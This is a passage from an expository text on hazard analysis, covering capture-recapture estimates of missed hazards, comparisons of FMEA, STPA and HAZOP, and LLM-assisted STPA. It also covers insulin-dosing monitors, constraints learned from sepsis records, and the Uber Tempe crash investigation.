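Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, apply this method, called capture-recapture, to hazards. If two teams find $N_1$ and $N_2$ hazards, with $N_{12}$ in common, the estimated total is

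$$N = \frac{N_1 N_2}{N_{12}}.$$

For the antibiotic teams, this gives

$$N = \frac{50 \times 50}{17} \approx 147.$$

On this estimate, each team found about a third of the possible failures. Together they found 83, or 56%, and both missed about 64. The estimate is only an illustration, since Shebl and colleagues did not make it and it relies on two assumptions that are probably false.

The estimate of 147 assumes that all failures are equally easy to find. If some are obvious, both teams will tend to list them, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. Suppose the process had 40 obvious failures, each of which a team had a 60% chance of finding, and 260 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. Each team would list 24 obvious and 26 obscure failures on average, 50 in all. They would share 14.4 obvious and 2.6 obscure ones, 17 in all. These match the observed numbers, but the true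 total would be 300.

The formula also assumes that the teams are independent. The two antibiotic teams worked for the same trust and presumably had similar training, so they may have missed the same failures, which would also make the estimate too low. But if one team knew more about prescribing and the other about laboratory tests, or if the two hospitals worked differently, the teams would have found fewer of the same failures, and the estimate would be too high.

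Matching the lists can also introduce error. If eight pairs of failures counted as different were really the same failures in different words, the overlap would be 25 and the estimate would fall to 100. On balance, 147 is more likely to be too low than too high, because failures surely vary a great deal in how easy they are to find, and the estimate leaves out any failure that neither team had a chance of finding.

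Caseley and colleagues tried the method on two contractors competing for a UK military contract for equipment on a land vehicle. Halfway through the assessment, the contractors had listed 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common, which gives an estimate of 67.5 hazards in total. By the end they had listed 40 and 41, with 35 in common, which gives an estimate of about 47. Together they had found 46.

This suggests that lists improve when experienced engineers have time to work on them. Each contractor spent about 350 hours on its preliminary hazard list, safety criteria and initial safety case. But a different auditor matched the lists the second time, so looser matching may explain some of the improvement. The contractors also followed the same standard, which could have led them to miss the same hazards. Each still missed a simple hazard that the other listed, excessive vibration in one case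 and poor ventilation in the other.

Teams that spend less time seem to get results much closer to those of the antibiotic teams. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, studied a London service in which pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five staff spent two hours on a structured what-if analysis (SWIFT), in which a team uses prompts to ask what would happen if a step went wrong. Five others, with the same mix of jobs, spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA. The SWIFT group found 61 risks and the FMEA group found 72, and each missed more than half of what the other found. The researchers estimated that there were 190 risks in total, of which the two groups together had found about 110.

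The groups also differed on serious risks. Of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated most serious and worth pursuing, the what-if group had found none in full and five in part. Matching the lists was hard here too. Two researchers who compared them separately agreed only moderately about which risks were the same, so they added a category for partial matches.

### Does any method find more?

The independent evidence is mixed on the claim by Leveson and Thomas that STPA finds everything the older methods find, and more.

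*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports the result most favourable to STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner trained 21 students, mostly master's students, in STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. Three groups of seven analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each. The study measured the share of all reported software safety requirements that each method produced.

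| Method | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.44 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.23 | 88 minutes |

All three differences in score were statistically significant, although each average covers only three group reports. The three scores add up to 1, so they appear to be each method's share of the requirements that the groups wrote down. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the score "recall", which normally means the share of all the right answers that a method finds. The scores show that STPA groups wrote about a third more requirements than FMEA groups, but not how many requirements all the groups missed. STPA also took longer, and per minute of work its groups wrote about 10% more requirements than FMEA groups.

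With more experienced analysts, STPA's lead nearly disappears. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Both methods found thirteen of the same hazards, while FMEA alone found eight and STPA alone found nine. The eight hazards that STPA missed directly contradict Leveson and Thomas's claim, and the study was published before their handbook.

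STPA did give more detailed causes, especially for late or missing signals. But FMEA found about as many software hazards, which are supposed to be STPA's strength. Neither analysis found a hazard that the researchers classed as human error. They suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but it depends on a driver noticing a warning, so it looks more like both analyses missed such hazards. The study was also a case study, not an experiment. The researchers had already published the STPA results when they compared them with a new FMEA, so the two lists may not be independent.

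HAZOP and STPA also performed similarly in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023), where three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP on driverless vehicles that share port roads with trucks and pedestrians. The teams took about the same amount of time and found mostly similar scenarios, though the study gives no counts. One reason is that the prompts overlap. For example, STPA's question about what happens if a controller does not give a command is close to HAZOP's guideword "omission". The main difference the researchers noticed was again that HAZOP can overlook an intended behaviour that is dangerous in some context.

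| Process | First list | Second list | On both | Different entries found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics, two FMEA teams | 50 | 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 |
| Warfarin service, SWIFT and FMEA | 61 | 72 | about 23 | about 110 | 190 |
| Military equipment, halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 68 |
| Military equipment, at the end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |
| Collision avoidance, FMEA and STPA | 21 | 22 | 13 | 30 | 36 |

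The last estimate, like the first, only applies the simple formula to published counts. In both hospital studies, about a fifth of the distinct entries were on both lists, although the antibiotic teams used the same method and the warfarin groups used two different ones. The choice of people may well matter as much as the choice of method. Caseley and colleagues cite earlier experiments that also suggest this, including one in which the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

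On this evidence, no method reliably finds more hazards than the others. STPA may produce a longer list but still miss hazards that an FMEA would find. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) likewise concludes that the two methods can identify different causes. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) still argues that HAZOP rests on an outdated idea of how accidents happen, but writes that scientific comparisons of the new tools with the old "are beginning". This position is more cautious than the handbook's and fits the evidence better.

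### Language models as hazard analysts

Using a second team or a second method takes more staff time, which language models could reduce. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to work through a modified form of STPA for a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of people the app could affect, 145 losses those people could suffer, and 1,159 hazards that could lead to those losses. The hazard step took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They then used the model, under human supervision, to merge similar hazards, which left 50.

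Some of the results were useful. The researchers say they would not have thought of the app recommending trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions" without the systematic search. But this entry combines two hazards. The app needs a map of protected areas to avoid damaging habitats, and current weather and closure data to avoid sending hikers into conditions that can kill them. A team that wrote one constraint for the entry could easily address only one of the hazards.

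Other entries are not hazards in Leveson and Thomas's sense. The lack of a central dashboard, for example, is at most one reason why staff might fail to notice a dangerous recommendation. The large total therefore shows that a model can produce ideas easily, but it doesn't show that the model found most of the dangers. Hong and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not compare their list with an expert team's or with real incidents. They also warn against relying on the model to judge which hazards matter, which they leave to developers.

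Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, address a different weakness, which is that a model may skip part of the analysis. Their tool, Constitutional Meta-STPA, first asks a language model to list the losses, the hazards, and the controllers with their commands. Ordinary software then creates four slots for every command, one for each way in which STPA says a command can be unsafe. If controller $c$ can give $a_c$ commands, the number of slots is

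$$4 \sum_c a_c.$$

The model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why that type does not apply. The software then creates a slot for a safety constraint against each unsafe action. Automatic checks flag problems such as missing entries, vague words and doubtful references to safety standards. If the checks find errors, the software withholds the PDF report unless an engineer records a reason for overriding them.

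This would probably have caught the omitted antibiotic dose. If the model had listed a nurse who can give a dose, the software would have created a slot for the nurse not giving it, and the model would have had to fill that slot. For failures of this kind, requiring an answer is clearly better than relying on a committee to remember them.

Tetteh and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o listed the fewest unsafe control actions, averaging 45 per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed the most, averaging 183. In another test, they gave a model 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as made-up citations or missing types of unsafe action. Adding 21 rules written for the task raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless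 and honest made almost no difference.

These tests measure how much the models write and how carefully, but not what share of the real hazards they find. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no safety engineers analysed the same systems for comparison. They also had the tool analyse its own design, and used keyword searches to check whether it mentioned eight known problems with tools of its kind. It mentioned three when given the original description and all eight when given a longer one that added no new components. Because the check relies on keywords, a longer list can score better simply by containing more words.

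### Full tables with missing rows

Tetteh and colleagues describe their tool's analysis as complete "by construction". The tool does fill every slot in its table, but the number of slots depends on lists that the model writes freely. When the tool analysed itself, GPT-4o's table had 48 entries and Claude Sonnet 4's had 248. At four entries per command, GPT-4o considered 12 commands and Claude Sonnet 4 considered 62, yet both tables had every slot filled.

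If an analysis leaves out a controller, its table has no row for that controller, and so no empty cell to show the gap. Suppose an analysis of the antibiotic process includes the doctor and the nurse but not the laboratory technician who phones the ward when a blood level is too high. The analyst will consider what happens if the nurse does not give the dose, but not what happens if the technician does not call.

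A missing harm is even harder to notice, because it can make a dangerous action look safe. One slot covers whether the nurse could continue gentamicin for too long. If the list of losses includes kidney damage but not deafness, the analysts might write a constraint that stops the drug when kidney tests get worse. The slot would then be filled in, but a patient whose kidneys are fine could still lose their hearing. If the list contained neither harm, the model could correctly write that continuing the drug leads to no listed hazard.

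Even a filled slot may contain no analysis. In one of the five-model tests, a model's answers for eight slots broke off partway, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". An engineer can find these cases in the tool's log, but a reader who only checks for blanks will miss them.

The tool can run several models and combine their lists, which should help, but it cannot easily show how much is still missing. Models trained on much of the same text are unlikely to be independent, so a capture-recapture estimate would probably be too low. Matching items across lists is also a severe problem. Tetteh and colleagues found that, for losses, hazards, unsafe actions and constraints, a program comparing words reported 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement between models than one comparing meanings.

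The warfarin study shows how an incomplete starting list affects people as well. Both groups worked from the same diagram, which covered only the steps the service controlled. Earlier investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, for instance when staff had to communicate with a patient's GP. Both lists largely omitted those risks. The FMEA group raised the question of whether patients understood their treatment, but set it aside because it did not fit the format. Potts and colleagues recommend that teams record such issues instead of rejecting them as out of scope, and review them regularly to see whether the scope should change.

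## Automated insulin dosing: clinical rules with limits learned from data

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Patients inject insulin or wear a pump, and some use an artificial pancreas. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) describes its three parts: a sensor under the skin that measures glucose, an algorithm that calculates the dose, and a pump that delivers it. The cycle typically repeats every five minutes, even while the patient sleeps, so nobody reviews each dose the way a doctor could with the AI Clinician.

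Too much insulin pushes glucose too low, which can cause a seizure, unconsciousness or death. Too little lets glucose climb, which damages tissue such as the retina and in extreme cases kills. A controller that stays far from one harm moves closer to the other. Insulin also acts slowly. The amount active in the body peaks roughly 75 minutes after a dose, and the pump cannot remove it. A dose can therefore be dangerous while the glucose reading is still normal, so a constraint on glucose alone may take effect too late.

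### From two hazards to twelve rules

*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a run-time monitor, a small program that checks each command before the pump carries it out. The researchers tested it on hand-written controllers, but it needs only the sensor readings and the commands, so it could also check a learned controller.

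They began with the accident model behind STPA and two hazards, too much insulin and too little. They then chose four measurements to describe the context: the glucose level, the amount of insulin still active in the body, and the trend in each. The controller's commands are to increase, decrease, keep or stop the insulin. The team identified the combinations of command and context that could lead to a hazard, which gave 12 rules. They didn't need exact limits at this stage. They only needed to know, for example, that cutting insulin is dangerous when glucose is high and rising and little insulin is active.

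The list's rules against increasing insulin apply only once glucose is below target and still falling, so none of them forbids an increase while glucose is above target, however much insulin is already active. If glucose is slightly high but falling fast, with several units of insulin still working, more insulin could push the patient dangerously low an hour or two later. This gap matters because Zhou and colleagues found one controller, OpenAPS, especially vulnerable to faults that set the insulin rate or the glucose reading to its maximum, and the extra insulin keeps working after the fault has gone.

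### One rule on a short trace

The team wrote the rules in Signal Temporal Logic, a notation for statements about measurements over time that a computer can check. In slightly simpler symbols than theirs, the first rule is

$$G_{[t_0,t_e]}\big(g > g^{*} \,\land\, g' > 0 \,\land\, I < \beta_1 \,\land\, I' < 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \neg u_1\big).$$

$G$ means "at every moment" between the start $t_0$ and the end $t_e$. Glucose is $g$, its target is $g^{*}$, and its rate of change is $g'$. Active insulin is $I$, and its rate of change is $I'$. The symbols $\land$ and $\Rightarrow$ mean "and" and "then", and $\neg u_1$ means that the controller must not issue command $u_1$, "decrease insulin". The whole formula means that whenever glucose is above target and rising, and active insulin is below the limit $\beta_1$ and falling, the controller must not reduce the insulin.

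Here is the rule applied to an invented trace, with a target of 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and a limit of 1.5 units. Glucose rises and active insulin falls throughout.

| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | Active insulin (units) | Command | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | 142 | 1.65 | Decrease | Allowed, since enough insulin is active |
| 22:05 | 144 | 1.55 | Keep | Allowed |
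| 22:10 | 147 | 1.45 | Keep | Allowed, since the rule covers only "decrease" |
| 22:15 | 150 | 1.35 | Decrease | Alarm |

The same command is acceptable at 22:00 and unsafe at 22:15. An alarm set at 180 mg/dL, the usual upper limit, would stay silent for another 50 minutes if glucose kept rising by 3 mg/dL every five minutes. The result depends heavily on $\beta_1$. A limit of 1.7 would have raised an alarm at 22:00, and a limit of 1.3 would not have raised one.

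### Fitting the limits

To fit $\beta_1$, the team took simulated runs in which the forbidden command had led to dangerously high glucose, and looked for a limit just above the active insulin in those runs. If $r = \beta_1 - I$ is the gap between the limit and a reading, the fitting program minimises the average of

$$e^{-r} + r - \frac{1}{1+e^{-2r}}.$$

This function is smallest when $r$ is about 0.5. Its value is about 1.2 if the limit is 2 units above a reading and about 5.4 if it is 2 units below. Minimizing it therefore keeps the limit close to the dangerous cases but strongly favors including them.

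Fitting the limits requires examples of harm. When Zhou and colleagues used only runs without faults, the monitor missed the hazard entirely in 9% of hazardous simulations. The examples should also come from the patient being monitored. For three simulated patients, limits fitted to a wider group missed 21% to 28% of hazards, while limits fitted to each patient missed at most 2%. A clinic could not safely collect such examples by deliberately giving a real patient wrong doses, so it would need a simulator that matches that patient well.

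### Tests with 17,640 simulated faults

The team paired two controllers with two simulators of diabetic patients, Glucosym and UVA-Padova, and used ten patient profiles in each. They ran 882 simulations of about 12 hours per profile, each with one temporary fault, such as a frozen glucose reading or an insulin rate stuck at maximum. About 34% of the runs on Glucosym and 39% on UVA-Padova became hazardous.

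To label the hazards, the team used a published risk score that puts both harms on one scale:

$$\text{risk}(g) = 10\,\big(1.509\,[(\ln g)^{1.084} - 5.381]\big)^2.$$

The score is close to zero at 112.5 mg/dL and about 22 at both 50 and 250, so a fall of 62.5 from 112.5 counts as much as a rise of 137.5. The team labelled a stretch of readings hazardous when its average low-glucose or high-glucose risk passed a set limit and was still increasing.

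The F1 score in the next table combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of hazards caught, and a perfect score is 1. The last two columns come from a second test in which the monitors could also change the dose.

| Monitor | F1, Glucosym | F1, UVA-Padova | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with fitted limits | 0.97 | 0.98 | 54.0% | 8 |
| Same rules, limits not fitted | 0.84 | 0.87 | Not reported | Not reported |
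| Recurrent neural network | 0.88 | 0.94 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Simpler neural network | 0.86 | 0.67 | 39.0% | 177 |
| Decision tree | 0.81 | 0.62 | 40.3% | 227 |
| Forecast from a model of physiology | 0.73 | 0.96 | 4.3% | 123 |

The fitted rules warned of a hazard about two hours ahead on average. The monitors learned from data alone warned about 40 minutes earlier, but less consistently and with more false alarms. On runs without faults, the F1 scores of the data-only monitors fell by at least 48.9%, against 3.9% for the rules. This is good evidence that clinical knowledge made the rules more robust to a change in the data. However, the rules' advantage over the recurrent network was small on UVA-Padova, and they gave a false alarm in about a tenth of the simulations that had no hazard.

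Preventing a hazard was harder than predicting one. The monitor's response was crude. It stopped insulin completely when it predicted low glucose and gave the maximum dose when it predicted high glucose. The team also blames the equipment, since an insulin pump alone cannot raise glucose quickly. The missing rule about active insulin may have made prevention harder still by delaying some alarms until most of an overdose was already in the body.

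The simulated patients never ate or exercised during the simulations, and the rules do not cover meals or exercise. Exercise makes insulin more effective, so a limit fitted to people at rest could be wrong for someone who has just exercised. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor depends heavily on accurate and complete rules. They also assume that the sensor readings are accurate or that another safeguard catches the bad ones.

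Analysts can look for missing rules by studying more than the pump and its controller. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to an insulin controller that researchers in Canada were developing with reinforcement learning. They studied the development process as well as the finished system, and the lead author met two reinforcement-learning researchers monthly for eight months. Analysts who study the development process can question a decision to train and test without meals, which is outside the scope of checks on individual pump commands.

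### Rules in the training loss

The rules can also guide the training of a neural network. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained networks to predict whether a command is unsafe, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + w\,|y - R|.$$

$L_{\text{data}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, $y$ is the network's prediction, and $R$ is 1 if any rule marks the command as unsafe and 0 otherwise. If a rule marks the command as unsafe and the network predicts a 0.2 chance of danger, the loss rises by $0.8w$. Unlike the dose-jump penalty as printed, this penalty changes smoothly with the network's weights, so it can guide training. With enough contrary data, the network can still learn to make predictions that contradict a rule, which helps if the rule is wrong but is dangerous if the data are wrong.

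A rule such as "increase insulin" also doesn't specify how much to give. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023; accepted for publication in 2025) adds a way to calculate the dose. One network forecasts glucose up to two hours ahead. If it predicts a hazard, a planning program from robotics finds a path back to the target range without changing glucose too fast. A second network, trained with the rules in its loss, converts that path into doses.

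Zhou and colleagues tested this on 6,545 hazardous simulations. KnowSafe kept glucose within 70 to 180 mg/dL in 92.8% of them, compared with 50.9% for rules alone and 52.7% for a similar system without the clinical knowledge. Another purely learned system reached 85.4%, but it intervened in 96.9% of the harmless simulations and created new hazards in 21.3% of them, while KnowSafe created none. The simulations left out meals and exercise. The team checked only the glucose forecasts against real patients' records, because the records rarely contain hazards and nobody could safely test the rest of the system on patients.

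A single glucose reading of 69 mg/dL violates a rule that glucose must always stay above 70. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator for total time, so engineers can instead require glucose to be below 70 for less than 4% of a day and above 180 for less than 25%. These limits are more realistic, but they don't account for how low glucose goes. With a reading every five minutes, a patient could spend 55 minutes at 39 mg/dL, a level at which people usually cannot function, and still meet the 4% limit. The system would need a second limit for severe lows.

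Researchers are also building safety checks into the controller. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a learned controller that checks every dose against a forecast with a calibrated margin of error, then against fixed safety rules. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) aims for provable safety when the patient's response to insulin is uncertain. Such a proof covers only the patients its equations describe.

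### Inferring constraints from doctors' decisions

A program can try to infer the rules that experts follow instead of asking experts for them. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) explains that inverse constrained reinforcement learning looks for constraints that an expert obeys without stating them. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a version that alternates between two steps. One step trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The other trains a classifier to tell the states that the policy reaches from those the expert reaches, and the classifier becomes the new constraint.

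That procedure lets the policy try things out, which nobody can allow on patients. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, adapted it to hospital records of sepsis treatment and mechanical ventilation, again from MIMIC-III. Their method has five steps:

1. Take the doctors' recorded treatments as examples of safe behaviour.
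2. Train a model to imitate the records. Given a patient's recent history and a target for future reward, it predicts the next dose and how the patient will respond.
3. Start the model from real patients' conditions and set the target unrealistically high. The model then produces more aggressive treatments, each ten steps or 40 hours long.
4. Train a cost function to give high costs to these invented treatments and low costs to the doctors' real ones. It looks at the whole history and gives more weight to critical moments.
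5. Train a treatment policy to earn reward while keeping its total cost below a limit.

Nobody checks whether the invented treatments are dangerous. The researchers report that most of the model's actions were within the normal range and only some were inappropriate for the patient. The cost function therefore learns to recognise treatment that differs from a doctor's, whether or not it is unsafe.

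In the sepsis records, doctors gave a vasopressor dose above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute at 2.27% of decision points. An earlier model without constraints did so at 7.44%, and changed the dose by more than 0.75 at 21%. The policy with the learned constraint did neither. Its highest dose was 0.11, near the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.2 range that Fang and colleagues call typical. They do not consider the policy overly conservative, but it never gives a high dose to a patient in severe shock, so it may have replaced the hazard of doses that are too high with the hazard of doses that are too low.

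The team compared the learned constraint with two written ones. A simple limit on high doses produced a policy that gave almost no vasopressor. The language model GPT-4 wrote a version that also penalised sudden changes, but the formula as printed covers only increases, so it does not penalise suddenly stopping the drug.

The evidence that the learned constraint improves treatment is weak. The main measure uses a sample with equal numbers of patients who lived and died, and gives the survival rate among the half whose doctors came closest to the policy's doses. Choosing half the patients at random would give about 50%. The policy scored 60.0% with the learned constraint and 58.9% with none, a difference smaller than the reported spread of either score. The measure also favours low doses, because the patients who received them were mostly less ill. On vasopressors alone, the policy that gave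 almost none scored 59.9%, well above the earlier model's 51.5%.

Other measures gave conflicting results for the sepsis policy. Weighted importance sampling, the method at issue in the AI Clinician dispute, ranked it first, but another estimate, which also uses a model of how patients respond, ranked it last, below choosing doses at random. For ventilation, always using the highest settings scored 1.01 on weighted importance sampling, compared with 0.86 for the learned policy. One sepsis figure also looks wrong. The root-mean-square difference between the policy's vasopressor doses and the doctors' is reportedly 1.13, compared with 0.32 for giving no vasopressor. If the policy's doses never exceed 0.11, its difference can be at most 0.43 (0.32 + 0.11).

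### Hazards missing from the rules or the records

The rule-based method cannot recover a hazard that the experts do not know about, because fitting changes the limits in the 12 rules but adds no new rules. Inferring constraints is more promising for such hazards, because doctors may avoid a danger by habit without being able to name it. The sepsis policy's lack of sudden jumps does not show that the method discovered this hazard, even though nobody had given it a rule about them. Its doses stay between 0 and 0.11, so they cannot jump by 0.75.

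What the records can teach depends on the training objective in step 4. Let $p_e(\tau)$ be how often a course of treatment $\tau$ appears in the doctors' records, $p_v(\tau)$ how often it appears among the invented treatments, and $C(\tau)$ its cost. Training maximises

$$\sum_{\tau} \big(p_v(\tau) - p_e(\tau)\big)\,\log C(\tau).$$

If the cost can take any value between a fixed minimum and maximum, the best choice is the maximum wherever the invented treatments are more common than the doctors' and the minimum wherever they are less common, regardless of whether the patients lived.

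Suppose doctors always avoided a dangerous action, so that $p_e = 0$. If the imitating model sometimes tries the action, training correctly gives it a high cost, but a harmless action that doctors never needed also gets a high cost. If the model never tries the dangerous action either, which is likely when it has learned only from those doctors, both terms are zero and training leaves the cost undetermined. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that different sets of constraints can explain the same behaviour, and that these methods look for the smallest set. The smallest set tends to leave out hazards that the examples give no evidence of. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses this problem. Assuming that experts act optimally can help, because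 an expert who passes up an easy reward probably has a reason.

The insulin rules are better suited to a danger that clinicians always avoid, because they come from physiology and don't require a case in the records. The data for the limit come from simulated faults, so the limit is only as accurate as the simulator.

The opposite problem arises when doctors often do something hazardous. Doctors in the AI Clinician's records left very low blood pressure almost untreated more than half the time. If the invented treatments did so less often, the formula would give inaction the lowest possible cost. That cost might be right, but the method would assign it even if all those doctors had been wrong. Fang and colleagues assume that the doctors' decisions are optimal and concede that this may not hold. A written rule stays just as strict when people often break it, but experts who share a bad habit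 may never write a rule against it.

The two methods could be useful together. If a learned cost is high for a combination that no rule covers, clinicians can ask why doctors avoid it, and add a rule if there is a good reason. This would miss hazards that clinicians neither know about nor avoid, which can only be found by looking at what happened to the patients.

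## Two self-driving car crashes: a pedestrian outside a crossing and a pedestrian under the car

A self-driving car records what its sensors detect and how its software responds, so investigators can trace a missed or misunderstood hazard second by second after a crash. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street. Both cars detected the woman several seconds before they hit her, and neither investigation found a failed part in the driving system.

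### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of detection

The woman in Tempe was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to be ready to take over. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did.

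The software sorted each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

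| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
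| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delays braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gently |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. That error alone need not have been fatal, because her steady movement across several lanes put her on a collision course whatever her classification. But each time the software reclassified her, it had only one position to work from, so it could not calculate her speed or direction. By the time it had a second position, it had also assigned her the goal of travelling along the lane.

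### A delay and two braking limits

Uber programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when the delay began. Uber had some reason for caution, because its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though sudden braking may not have been the cause.

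After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within two limits. Deceleration could not exceed 7 metres per second squared, and it could not build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. If the software could not avoid the collision within those limits, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

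The limits probably mattered more than the delay. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began, travelling at 19.3 metres per second. The distance needed to stop from speed $v$ at deceleration $a$ is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If the brakes had responded instantly, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, just short of the pedestrian. At Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 27 metres. The second limit, on how quickly braking could increase, was even more restrictive, because deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Even without the delay, the software would have judged the collision unavoidable, and the main difference would have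 been an earlier alarm.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes were not able to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its braking system would have responded to 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber's constraint against needless braking had therefore weakened the car's protection against a worse hazard.

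### A hazard that Uber trained its operators for

The NTSB found that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but it did not assign them a goal, such as crossing the road. It could predict that they would cross only from their movement, and only if it classified them as a pedestrian continuously, which it failed to do in this crash. The car would have scored well on a test that checked only whether its sensors detected an object, since they had detected the pedestrian for 5.6 seconds.

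Other people at Uber knew that jaywalking was a hazard. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Their training included a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians, some of them jaywalking. So Uber had left its operators to control the hazard, with no corresponding requirement for the path-prediction software.

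After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for the possibility that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk was crossing, and to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. Uber also removed the delay, raised the second braking limit from 5 to 20, and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact. When Uber simulated the crash with the newer software, the car recognised the woman 88 metres away and braked in time. The engineers knew by then which scenario the software had to handle, so the simulation is good evidence that they could have met the missing requirement, but weak evidence of how the software would perform in other scenarios.

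### The operator and the company

The NTSB concluded that the operator's inattention was the probable cause. A television programme was streaming on the operator's phone throughout the trip. The operator looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

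People are very poor at watching for rare failures, however, and they get worse as the automated system gets more reliable. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber seldom reviewed the recordings. Its occasional checks had still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year. The division testing the cars had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The investigators named Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing causes, along with the woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

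This does not excuse the software design. If engineers rely on an operator to control a hazard, the operator is part of the system, and someone has to check that this safeguard works too.

### From a crossing to three numbers

An example in the AMLAS guidance shows how a requirement for a pedestrian detector can leave out a person like the woman in Tempe. It comes from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020). The hazard is a self-driving car failing to stop for someone on a crossing, so the constraint is that the car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. The researchers turned this constraint into a distance, a position tolerance and a detection rate.

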